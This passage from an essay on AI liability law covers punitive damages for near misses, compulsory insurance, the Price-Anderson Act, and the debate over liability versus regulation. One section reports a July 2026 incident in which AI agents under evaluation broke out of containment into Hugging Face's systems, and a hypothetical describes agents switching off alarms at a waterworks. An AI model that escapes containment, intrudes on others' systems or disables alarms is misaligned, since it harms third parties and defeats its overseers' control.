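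His second reply is that the estimates can be noisy as long as they are not biased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But a developer cannot pay more than it has. Suppose half of juries would award $19.8 billion for the waterworks accident and the other half would award nothing. The average award is the correct $9.9 billion, but the developer can pay only $10 billion of the larger award, so its average payment is about $5 billion. Noise therefore weakens the incentive even when juries are unbiased, because bankruptcy reduces only the payments for awards that are too high.

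A drawback of Weil's scheme is that it would produce very few awards, each large enough to ruin most companies. Rhee argues in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages* that the standard economic theory concentrates on liability that injurers escape and neglects the unpredictability of the awards, which can put companies in financial distress. The Supreme Court was also concerned about unpredictability in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker*, a 2008 case about an oil spill.

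### Limits in the US Constitution

The Constitution forbids states to take property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has read this as a limit on punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) it rejected a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 when BMW sold him a repainted car as new. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be acceptable.

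Nearly all the awards in these proposals exceed that level. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's clinical trial example and 990 to 1 for the $9.9 billion award in the waterworks accident. Hanson's $176 million award, of which $166 million is punitive, has a ratio of over 16 to 1. With a limit of nine to one, the punitive damages for a $10 million accident could not exceed $90 million. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, the expected punitive damages would cover at most $900,000 of the $99 million gap.

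Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples. The most helpful is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of losses, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions if it had succeeded. The case resembles a near miss, but TXO had acted in bad faith, and the Court later explained in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that the potential harm it had in mind was harm to the plaintiff. It ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's awards would be based almost entirely on potential harm to such people. This seems to me a more serious obstacle than the ratio, because it affects the purpose of his proposal and not only the size of the awards.

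Legislation would solve part of the problem. A state can pass a statute to remove its requirement of malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks a statute would also give developers the fair warning that due process requires. He thinks legislatures are more likely to make the change than courts, which would have to change their rules for all punitive damages, not just for AI. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a report published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, also recommends expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic, uninsurable risks.

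However, a state law cannot override a constitutional limit. Legislators might have more success if they replaced the punitive damages with a civil penalty, calculated from the risk and paid to the government. Because the government would collect it on the public's behalf, the penalty could cover danger to people outside the lawsuit, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

### Windfalls

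If the 40 residents shared $9.9 billion, each would receive about $247 million for an illness that cost her $250,000. Many would find such a payment absurd, and it would give people a motive to get themselves slightly hurt by an AI system.

The developer has the same incentive to be careful whoever receives the money, so the surplus doesn't have to go to the victims. Weil proposes sending part of it to a fund for AI safety, which would require legislation. In June 2024 Hanson added a line to his post asking for most of the money to go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. He wrote that victims should get not much more than *D*, but *D* is the whole award, so he presumably meant *H*.

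Sending punitive damages to a fund instead of the victims makes it easier for a developer to buy the victims off. If a resident would keep $1 million from a trial and the developer faces a $9.9 billion award, both would gain from a $2 million settlement. The fund would get nothing, so a statute would have to give it a say in any settlement.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) says the breach revealed weakened safeguards and failed containment, the same failures that would occur in the worst scenarios.

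This is close to the kind of event Hanson and Weil had in mind, but the compensable harm is less obvious than in the waterworks accident. A company that suffers an intrusion has to pay people to investigate it and repair its systems, and may lose business. Accident law seldom covers purely financial losses like these. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim if a court treated the intrusion as interference with its property. Weil's route to strict liability might not help, because the rule on abnormally dangerous activities concerns the risk of physical harm.

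Hanson's formula would give a wide range of damages. The systems were clearly acting as agents, and frontier models can generally do a wide range of tasks, so at least two of his conditions were arguably met. The failure of containment is some evidence of negligent monitoring. It is harder to decide whether the agents were fighting their owner for control, since an agent may break out of a test to complete the task it was given. A court would also need to know whether the agents hid what they were doing, and whether anything they took counts as stolen property. A break-in alone is not evidence that a system has improved itself or that its values have changed. *N* could therefore be anywhere from two to six. If Hugging Face had lost $2 million (an invented figure), and *M* were $1 million and *F* were 2, OpenAI would owe between $12 million and $192 million.

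Under Weil's framework, the elasticity would probably be high, because better containment during tests would have prevented the intrusion and would also reduce the chance that a more capable model escapes. The jury would then have to estimate how much risk of catastrophe OpenAI should have foreseen when it began the evaluation. Under current law, OpenAI would owe punitive damages only if it had been at least reckless.

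The case also shows how punitive damages could reduce safety testing. Evaluators often weaken a model's safeguards on purpose to find out the worst it can do. If accidents during such tests led to billion-dollar awards, a developer might run fewer of them and release models that it understood less well. Damages based on a correct estimate of the risk would discourage this, because releasing an untested model is more dangerous than testing it in a secure environment. But after an accident during a test, a jury might not give the developer much credit for having run it.

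Finally, a court can award punitive damages only if somebody sues. Weil's essay, dated 29 July, uses the breach as evidence about safeguards and mentions no claim for damages. A company that depends on good relations with AI developers might well prefer a private settlement to a public trial. If it settled, no jury would estimate how close the incident had come to something worse, and the developer would pay for the repairs and little else.

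## How would compulsory insurance work, and what could it not cover?

Under a compulsory insurance law, a developer would have to show a regulator that it held a stated amount of liability cover before it trained or released a model. The developer would therefore pay premiums before anything had gone wrong, whereas punitive damages are awarded only after an accident, if at all.

In the waterworks story, the insurer would owe the residents whatever a court ordered the developer to pay, up to the policy's limit. Before signing, it would want to know whether the developer's agents switch off alarms. It could charge less if the developer had tested for this, or refuse to cover the developer until it ran the test. The developer could then weigh the cost of the test against a definite saving on its premium.

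A company buys voluntary insurance to protect its own money, so it has little reason to buy more cover than it has assets to lose. The developer with $10 billion would lose everything in a $1 trillion catastrophe whether or not it held another $90 billion of cover, because the insurer's money would go to the victims. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, a fair premium for that cover would be $9 million, and the developer would get almost nothing for it.

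A legal duty to insure also helps counter developers' overconfidence. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes a "winner's curse": the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger. If such a developer puts the chance of disaster at one in a million and its insurer puts it at one in 10,000, the developer has to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate.

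On the other hand, a developer may take less care once somebody else is paying, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers respond by inspecting their customers, leaving them to pay the first part of each loss, and refusing claims after gross negligence. Refusing those claims would leave the residents with nothing, so a compulsory scheme would probably have to forbid it. Weil would prefer the insurer to pay only after the developer's own assets run out. If the insurer paid first, the developer in the example could cause $90 billion of harm without losing any of its own money.

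### How much cover would be enough?

In Shavell's formula, compulsory cover of *I* adds to the developer's assets *y*. If the premium reflects the risk, the developer minimises *x* + *p*(*y* + *I*). With $90 billion of cover, the most that the developer and its insurer can pay together rises to $100 billion. The developer's expected payment rises from $1 million to $10 million, of which $9 million is the premium. It still does not pay for the other $90 million of the $100 million expected harm.

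The tenfold increase would not change the developer's decision about the safeguard that costs $20 million and halves the chance of catastrophe, because the safeguard would now save the developer only $5 million. The safeguard would break even only if the developer could pay $400 billion in damages.

| Most the developer can pay | Expected payment | Expected harm left unpriced | Saving from the $20 million safeguard |
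|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (assets only) | $1 million | $99 million | $0.5 million |
| $12 billion ($2 billion of cover) | $1.2 million | $98.8 million | $0.6 million |
| $30 billion ($20 billion of cover) | $3 million | $97 million | $1.5 million |
| $100 billion ($90 billion of cover) | $10 million | $90 million | $5 million |
| $400 billion ($390 billion of cover) | $40 million | $60 million | $20 million |

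Nobody sells policies as large as those in the last two rows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) found that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and that no company's combined cover exceeds about $20 billion. A single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of the surplus, about $1.1 trillion, that American property and casualty insurers together hold to absorb losses on everything they insure.

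Insurers consider more than the size of a possible loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts criteria for insurability that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Losses should be random, insurers should be able to assess them, the largest possible loss should have a limit, and both sides should find the premium acceptable. Losses from an AI catastrophe have no obvious upper limit, and insurers have no history of claims from which to estimate how likely one is.

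### From $2 billion to $100 billion

The blogger Peter McCluskey, responding to Hanson's post in 2023, wanted the world's most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He guessed that liability would supply about a tenth of the ideal incentive, the same share as in the example where the developer can pay $100 billion. He worried most about a laboratory that is overconfident about safety but rational enough to respond to the cost of a medium-sized accident.

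Even with an international agreement, McCluskey saw a 55 per cent chance that risky research would escape the insurance requirement, mostly because nobody could define which research was risky enough to need it. He gave a 10 per cent chance to the outcome he hoped for, in which insurers would first ask more than $10 billion for a policy and about eighteen months later sell several at $3 billion each. He saw only a 5 per cent chance of an important safety benefit, though he thought that chance worth having. He also expected some countries to tolerate insurers whose policies would not pay out.

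Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A model that could help an amateur build a weapon would need more cover than one that could not, whoever had trained it. This ties the requirement to the source of the danger, but nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the developer and its insurer would have to forecast its capabilities to insure the training run.

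*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, which Weil wrote with colleagues from the Institute for Law & AI, Oxford and the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, explains why AI agents need compulsory cover more than self-driving cars do. A carmaker can pay for a steady stream of crashes out of revenue, and the crashes should become rarer as the software improves. Agents might do little damage for years and then cause a catastrophe, and the danger that they will be misused or pursue goals of their own should grow as they become more capable. Many developers are also start-ups that could not pay large damages. For harms too large for any insurer to cover, the paper relies instead on punitive damages after near misses. Aioi's research company funded the work, and insurers would gain from the laws the paper recommends.

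Trout also has an interest in the subject, since he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer. His proposal is narrower. Only the few frontier developers would have to insure, and only against named catastrophes, with policies of about $2 billion or more. Insurers normally exclude weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure, but they could not do so in these policies. Developers could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout objects to captives because they would do little to correct a parent's optimism about risk. A captive funded only by its parent also adds nothing to what victims can collect.

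Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects no offers much above $500 million. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which would equal the expected losses if the policy paid out in full once every 10 to 17 years. Such a price might delay a reckless launch, but it would reward the $20 million safeguard only if the insurer noticed it and lowered the premium.

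Trout would encourage developers to obtain the $2 billion of cover by forming a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they failed to form one, the government would make insurers pool their money to offer the policies. Even with this cover, the expected payment in the example would rise by only $200,000, as the table shows.

Trout accepts that insurance would do little about developers' lack of assets to pay damages. When he wrote, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could have paid a $20 billion award themselves, though many start-ups could not. He thinks the race for market share, neglect of safety research and founders' optimism distort developers' decisions more than a lack of assets does. His case for compulsory insurance therefore rests mainly on the idea that insurers would supervise developers, as they supervise nuclear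 power stations.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s American electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It covers the public's claims for injury and property damage after an accident at a commercial plant, and it encouraged investment by limiting what each operator could owe, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*. The money comes in layers:

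- The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. The requirement rose from $450 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.
- If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, whichever plant had the accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the maximum at about $158 million for each of 95 reactors.
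- Above those two layers, the industry's liability ends.

The first two layers total about $15.5 billion by the Congressional Research Service's figures and more than $16 billion by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and they pay in instalments. In 2018 these payments were capped at $19 million a year per reactor, which protects owners but could make victims wait.

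Congress would have to approve any payment above the limit, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018). The federal government is therefore committed to less than people imply when they call it the insurer of the third layer. As of 2018, no accident had caused damage to the public beyond the first layer, so the arrangement was untested. Congress has since extended the Act to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

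### What carries over to AI

Kierans and colleagues consider civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examined, though they concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. The parallel is strongest in the duty to carry insurance, which addresses the judgment-proof problem.

The shared second layer is also attractive, because developers who had to pay for one another's accidents would have a reason to watch their rivals. But the nuclear scheme divides the cost among 95 reactors, and there are only a few frontier developers. If six developers had to raise $90 billion, each would owe $15 billion. They would also have to raise it when their own value had fallen, because an AI catastrophe would probably depress the value of every developer at once, whereas an electricity company that owed money after a nuclear accident would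 still have power to sell.

The limit on liability is the worst part to copy. A $16 billion limit would cut the expected payment of a developer with $500 billion of assets from $50 million to $1.6 million. The European Parliament's 2020 draft, which capped liability and tied insurance to the caps, would have had a similar effect. Trout would avoid this by setting the limit well above what developers could pay unaided. He also suggests that raising the limit far above $200 billion would not make developers spend more on safety, but he offers no data for this. In the example, a developer able to pay $200 billion would save $10 million by adopting the safeguard and would still decline it.

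Lawyers would also have to define the event that triggers the cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover is needed for incidents of different severity. Trout's possible criteria include a minimum loss, particular technical failures, the use of certain weapons and damage to critical infrastructure. He would include events that could easily have become catastrophes. The poisoning of 200 residents might qualify because it involved a waterworks, which is critical infrastructure, or fail to qualify because the $50 million loss is modest. A nuclear accident is easier to recognise and happens at a licensed site, whereas a thief can copy an AI model and run it anywhere.

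*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that private insurers cover the first losses from AI and the state cover the excess. If the government committed to this in advance, it could ask for something in return, such as better security, more disclosure or a share of the premiums. A free guarantee would be worse than none, because developers would expect a rescue and take less care.

Trout wants the government to charge a fee before each large training run, which would put a price on that guarantee. In the example, insurance already prices $10 million of the expected harm, so a fee of $90 million would price the rest. If the safeguard halved both the fee and the expected payment, it would save the developer $50 million, and the developer would buy it. A fee could work even for extinction, when the government could not compensate anyone either, because it would then be more a tax on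 risk than insurance. Trout would return the money to the industry for research into reducing that risk. But a government that guessed the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million would charge a hundredth of the correct fee.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Trout's best evidence that insurers can judge risk comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those that do badly. Its ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports. A 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government estimated once in 20,000. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

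This evidence has two weaknesses. Insurers add a margin to their premiums when they are unsure of a risk, so a high premium may reflect their caution more than their knowledge of the risk. A government inspector and an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also oversee nuclear plants. The institute once forced out a utility's chief executive by telling his board about warnings he had ignored. It is therefore difficult to say how much of the plants' safety came from the insurers.

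The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have collected cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information instead of preventing harm. An insurer that pays for safety research may also lose the benefit when a competitor offers the safer customer a lower price. Trout thinks a single specialist insurer would avoid this last problem, and even the sceptics accept that specialists can reduce losses.

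If developers are liable only for negligence, a monopoly insurer can keep claims down by keeping the usual standard of care low. It would insist that every developer run the customary tests, but it would gain less from inventing better ones. Strict liability removes the incentive to keep the standard low.

Cyber insurance is probably a closer guide to AI insurance than nuclear insurance is, because attackers adapt and software changes quickly. American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 per cent of their premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which caused about $3 billion of insured losses. They had priced the market as a whole well enough to profit, but they had also excluded or limited many catastrophic losses, and their profit does not show that each customer paid according to its own risk. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the cyber record that insurers will struggle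 to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. If they are right, taking precautions would do little to lower a developer's premium.

Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do when they require two-factor authentication. They can also base premiums on the scale of a developer's business. This might slow deployment, but it would not reward a developer for safety work that outsiders cannot easily verify.

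Insurers do worst with dangers they have not thought of. Before September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. Governments had not foreseen the attacks either, as Trout points out, but insurers can withdraw from a market after a shock. If the law makes cover compulsory, their withdrawal stops the AI industry. Some people worried about AI would welcome that result, though a legislature would face great pressure to suspend the rule.

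### The market in 2025 and 2026

Most of the insurance that AI companies held in 2025 did not mention AI. A general liability policy might pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injured someone, and a policy for professional errors might pay for a costly mistake in software. According to Trout, brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright claims. Insurers worry because courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. The reinsurer Swiss Re has warned of "silent AI", meaning AI risks that ordinary policies cover by accident.

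In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. At about the same time, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. A business that uses AI may therefore have to buy separate cover for AI risks.

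Some insurers sell specialist cover for AI. Aioi Nissay Dowa has a policy for businesses whose generative AI tools infringe copyright. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from chatbots and other AI tools that perform badly. These policies suit frequent, modest losses that insurers can learn to price from claims.

Existing policies leave the largest losses uncovered. Trout is almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures. An insurer might well argue that the last exclusion applies to a poisoned water supply. Even without that exclusion, policies limit the payment for a single underlying error, however many people sue. With a limit of $5 million, the 200 residents would each receive $25,000 from the insurer, a tenth of their average loss.

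## Was the scholarship too immature in 2023?

Governments may have left out liability for catastrophes because nobody had worked it out well enough to adopt. In Kingdon's account, policy windows are short and officials rarely wait for an unfinished proposal. If that happened in 2023, governments should mostly have adopted the ideas that experts had developed in detail and left out the rest.

A liability proposal is ready when a legislator could draft a bill from it. The bill would have to specify who pays, for which harms, whether they must have been careless, how a court sets the amount and where the money comes from. By 2023, legal scholars had answered most of these questions for AI in general, but not for catastrophes caused by frontier models.

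### Decades of work on cars and robots

Curtis Karnow published a law review article on liability for networks of AI programs in 1996. In 2014 the Georgetown law professor David Vladeck asked who should pay when a driverless car crashes and nobody can find out why. He recommended strict liability, with the companies that built the car sharing the cost, so the victim would not have to prove which of them had made a mistake.

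In 2016, Matthew Scherer proposed combining liability with regulation. He wanted Congress to create an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. The makers and sellers of a certified system would be liable only for negligence. Companies could skip certification, but the makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for accidents even if they had been careful. The waterworks resident would have had a much easier claim against a developer that had skipped certification.

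Other scholars had addressed more of the problem by 2020. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin designed a system of manufacturer responsibility for automated vehicles, and Christiane Wendehorst examined when European law should impose strict liability for AI. Jin Yoshikawa proposed replacing most lawsuits over AI injuries with social insurance that would pay victims regardless of who was at fault. In 2020, the European Parliament turned some of these ideas into a complete draft law.

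Ramakrishnan surveyed this work and found that most of it was about systems that do one job, such as driving a car or diagnosing a disease. Such systems usually cause accidents one at a time, and their makers can usually pay for the damage. When tort scholars turned to general-purpose models in 2023, they wrote mainly about speech, for example whether a developer is liable if its chatbot defames someone.

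Scholars had also paid little attention to negligence, the only liability rule that clearly applied to AI developers. Andrew Selbst observed in 2020 that the literature on AI and tort law had mostly set negligence aside, and Ramakrishnan thinks the subject remained underexplored. Many scholars assumed that negligence suited AI badly and went straight to the alternatives. A senator's adviser in 2023 would therefore have found many proposals to replace the existing law but little analysis of what it already required.

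### Catastrophe arrives late

Very little research before 2024 dealt with liability for catastrophes caused by frontier models. By the end of 2023, each of the five questions had at least a partial answer, but nobody had combined the answers. The Future of Life Institute and Arnold had said who should pay and under what rule. Hanson had proposed a formula for the amount but left its main values open, and McCluskey had suggested how much insurance developers should carry. None of the four proposals was a law journal article.

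The literature then grew quickly. Weil circulated his paper in January 2024, and later that year Renee Henson published an article defending strict liability for catastrophic harms from AI. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, published two reports, including *Liability for harms from AI systems* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024). LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), the insurance study that Weil wrote with Oxford and Aioi Nissay Dowa, followed in November. Kierans and colleagues published their paper in May 2025, and Ramakrishnan's article appeared in June 2026.

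Weil's scheme was unfinished when his paper appeared. In the paper he treated harms above $1 trillion as uninsurable, but a few months later he told Filan that insurance policies seemed to stop at about $10 billion. He called the true limit an open question that needed exploring "before this is fully ready to implement". The limit determines which part of his scheme covers a given disaster. If it were $1 trillion, ordinary damages and insurance would cover a possible $100 billion accident, but if it were $10 billion, a court would have to add the risk of that accident to the punitive damages for a near miss. Weil suggested starting with a low limit and raising it for any developer that could buy more insurance.

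The other RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, is a 65-page guide to existing American law by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, published in August 2024. It has chapters on negligence, product liability, abnormally dangerous activities, public nuisance, free speech and Section 230, but none on insurance.

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) found that developers already faced considerable liability for large-scale harm, especially if they neglected rigorous safety measures. The general duty to take reasonable care applies to them even if no legislature writes a rule for AI. Courts give a lot of weight to industry practice, so a developer that skips a common precaution without an equally good substitute is more likely to be found negligent.

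Scholars were much less sure how the cases would turn out. Each state has its own tort law, so after a disaster that crossed state borders, a developer could face many lawsuits under different rules. Outcomes are especially hard to predict when someone has misused the AI. Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable, but some require it to have been especially foreseeable, and others reject such claims even when it was foreseeable. States already disagree in this way about the liability of gun manufacturers.

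Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey also recognised that a developer's assets limit what it can lose, and that some developers may dismiss serious risks because they hold unusual views. They suggested that policymakers might clarify or change liability rules, set minimum safety requirements, or both, but their main findings include no specific rule for Congress to enact. A legislator could easily have concluded from their work that existing law was strong enough to leave unchanged.

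This history partly supports the immaturity explanation, because the most useful research on catastrophic liability appeared after the measures of 2023. But the older work on strict liability and certification was already available, and advocates could have adapted it.

### What governance researchers were studying

Specialists in AI governance worked mainly on tools other than liability in 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed three building blocks for regulating frontier models: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways of making developers comply. To enforce compliance, they suggested giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations, or requiring licences.

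In May 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues published a survey of what experts wanted from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. They asked 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society about fifty possible practices. On average, 98 per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, allow outside audits, restrict how people use their models and conduct red-teaming. Liability insurance was not one of the fifty practices. The survey concerned what companies should do themselves, so new legal rules were outside its scope, but a company can buy insurance without them.

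Both Anderljung and Schuett worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. When the White House asked for views on AI policy that year, GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that reports on large training runs be compulsory and that cloud computing companies check the identity of customers who bought very large amounts of computing power. Biden's order in October required such reports and directed the Commerce Department to propose rules on identifying foreign customers.

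The overlap would make sense if officials used what specialists had prepared. But researchers may instead have studied testing and reporting because they expected governments to be interested. Tests for dangerous capabilities were themselves very new in 2023, and NIST had not yet written any guidance on how to red-team a frontier model.

### Twelve unfinished ideas

A fairer test compares liability with other ideas that were equally unfinished. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) is a convenient source because Muehlhauser considered all twelve ideas unfinished. The table compares his list with the official text of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Neither Muehlhauser nor the White House made this comparison, and another reader might classify some of the ideas differently.

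| Muehlhauser's idea, April 2023 | Did it appear in the order of October 2023? |
|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | Loosely: a consultation on models with published weights |
| Security features built into advanced chips | No |
| Tracking advanced chips and licensing large clusters | In weaker form: owners report large clusters |
| Tracking and licensing frontier models | In weaker form: developers report training |
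| Compulsory information security | In weaker form: developers report their protections |
| Compulsory testing, partly by independent auditors | In weaker form: federal guidance, and reports of test results |
| Funding for research on alignment, interpretability and evaluation | In part: evaluation tools at the Department of Energy |
| Funding for research on defensive information security | Loosely: pilot projects that use AI to find flaws in government software |
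| Antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety | No |
| Compulsory incident reports | In part: a framework for recording AI errors in healthcare |
| Clearer liability for developers | No |
| Means of quickly shutting down clusters and training runs | No |

Biden's executive order included weaker versions of four of the twelve ideas and something related to another four. It omitted the remaining four, including liability. All twelve were unfinished, so immaturity cannot by itself explain why only some got into the order.

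Biden left the details of unfinished ideas to agencies, as he did with the computing threshold for reports. Congress could likewise have required developers to carry insurance and let an agency decide how much. Immature scholarship also does not explain why Biden ordered studies of several other subjects but not of liability.

The comparison cannot prove that immaturity was unimportant. Muehlhauser wrote that experts had begun drafting details for "most" of his ideas, and liability may have been one of the exceptions. He was writing in April, and some ideas developed a good deal between then and October, as the work on reporting by Anderljung and colleagues shows. A duty to report is also much easier to design than a duty to pay, because the government can collect a company's test results without deciding how safe the model should have been, while a court has to decide that before it can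 award damages for negligence.

Liability is also only one of the twelve ideas, of which Biden adopted four. If he had chosen the four at random, liability would have had a two in three chance of being left out, so its absence would not have been surprising. And the comparison covers only an executive order, which favours ideas that a president can carry out alone. An antitrust exemption, like a new right to damages, would normally require Congress.

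The explanation also predicts that detailed proposals should have done well. Detail may have been necessary, but it was not enough. In Europe, Parliament's 2020 draft law and the Commission's AI Liability Directive were both complete legal texts, and neither became law, though the new product liability rules did. In the United States, Arnold gave the senators twelve specific recommendations, and the account of their forum included none of them.

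### Should liability lead or follow?

Even the people who knew most about catastrophic liability disagreed about its role. In May 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung described it in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* as a stopgap until the United States had proper regulation, and as a useful supplement afterwards. If they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. Weil replied that August that liability should be the main policy, and that other policies should cover what it could not.

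Shavell had set out a way to analyse this choice forty years earlier. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he gave four conditions that determine which of the two works better:

- whether regulators or the people creating a risk know more about it
- whether those people could pay for all the harm they might cause
- how likely they are to escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run.

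Liability works well when the people creating a risk understand it better than any official. Regulation works better when those people could not pay for the harm or would probably escape suit, because a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. Liability is usually cheaper to run, since courts deal only with accidents that happen, while regulators have to supervise everybody. Shavell thought that some of these conditions often favor liability while others favor regulation, which is why societies commonly use both.

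#### Knowledge

Both sides in 2024 agreed that developers knew more about their models than officials did. Van der Merwe and colleagues counted this in favour of tort law, because a court can judge the precautions in a particular case after an accident, while a regulator has to set rules in advance and keep them up to date. But they doubted that judges and juries had the expertise to do this well, and many of the experts who could advise the courts have close ties to the developers.

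Weil went further and argued that regulators can write rules for nuclear power stations because engineers know how to make them safe, but that no rules short of a ban on the most capable models could guarantee that AI is safe. For the same reason, he rejected the suggestion he found in their article that the Price-Anderson Act might be a good model. The Act's limit on liability passes the largest risks to the public, and he wanted developers and their insurers to bear them.

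However, a developer can know more than a regulator and still not know enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues shared Trout's worry about the winner's curse, and pointed out that regulators can require the same precautions from every developer, whatever each believes about its own model.

#### Ability to pay and escape from suit

Inability to pay is the strongest argument for regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues added that a developer might pay even less than it could afford, because judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms when they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair. The researchers considered safety requirements the obvious remedy.

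Weil agreed that existing law failed here but thought punitive damages for near misses could fix it. That remedy would work better for medium-sized disasters and rich developers than for the largest risks.

Some developers would never be sued. Van der Merwe and colleagues gave the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and whose victim never learns that AI was involved. A harm may also be spread across so many people that none of them has enough reason to sue, or, like interference in an election, it may not count as an injury.

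Weil expected AI accidents to be easier to trace than many other harms. He compared them with climate change, where economists can estimate the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. A tax suits that problem. He argued that liability suits AI because it is hard to put a price on a company's conduct in advance, but a court can often trace an accident to a particular system.

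He accepted that this would not always work. If Meta published a model that Chinese companies learned from to catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a dangerous one, no court would hold Meta responsible for the resulting accident. In *The limits of liability*, Weil added that a court may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country, and that governments are often immune from suit. Officials also care more about politics than about damages, so liability would have little effect on AI developers if the state took them over.

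#### Cost and delay

Van der Merwe and colleagues thought tort law might develop too slowly. A claim can take several years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and most cases settle before a judge has to decide a new question of law. Weil answered that developers respond to the damages they expect, so a legislature could set the rules before the first lawsuit. This is a good answer for the long run, but it means his scheme also needed the legislation that was missing in 2023.

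Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, but this advantage is probably smaller for frontier AI than for most activities. A regulator would have to supervise only a handful of developers, which is much cheaper than inspecting every driver or factory, and proving in court how a model caused an injury would require expensive experts on both sides.

Overall, Shavell's conditions favour regulation for the largest catastrophes, but liability still has an important role in smaller ones, where developers can pay and victims know whom to sue. The two sides were closer than their headlines suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues also wanted legislators to consider changing tort law, and Weil accepted some direct regulation, such as cybersecurity rules for frontier laboratories.

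Their exchange also shows how much remained unsettled in mid-2024. Van der Merwe and colleagues wanted more research on what reasonable care should require of a frontier developer, when strict liability would be better, and whether developers that met certain standards should be protected from lawsuits. They noted that the public did not know whether frontier developers held liability insurance.

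In September 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, because understanding of AI safety was at an early stage and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He wanted the United States to build on tort law instead. By June 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging, and he called regulation urgent.

He had also found reasons why liability might make developers less safe. A developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that claimants can use against it, so it may prefer not to investigate. This matters more for AI than for most industries, because society relies on AI developers to discover the risks. A developer that expects a lawsuit to bankrupt it also has little more to lose, so it may rush out an even riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

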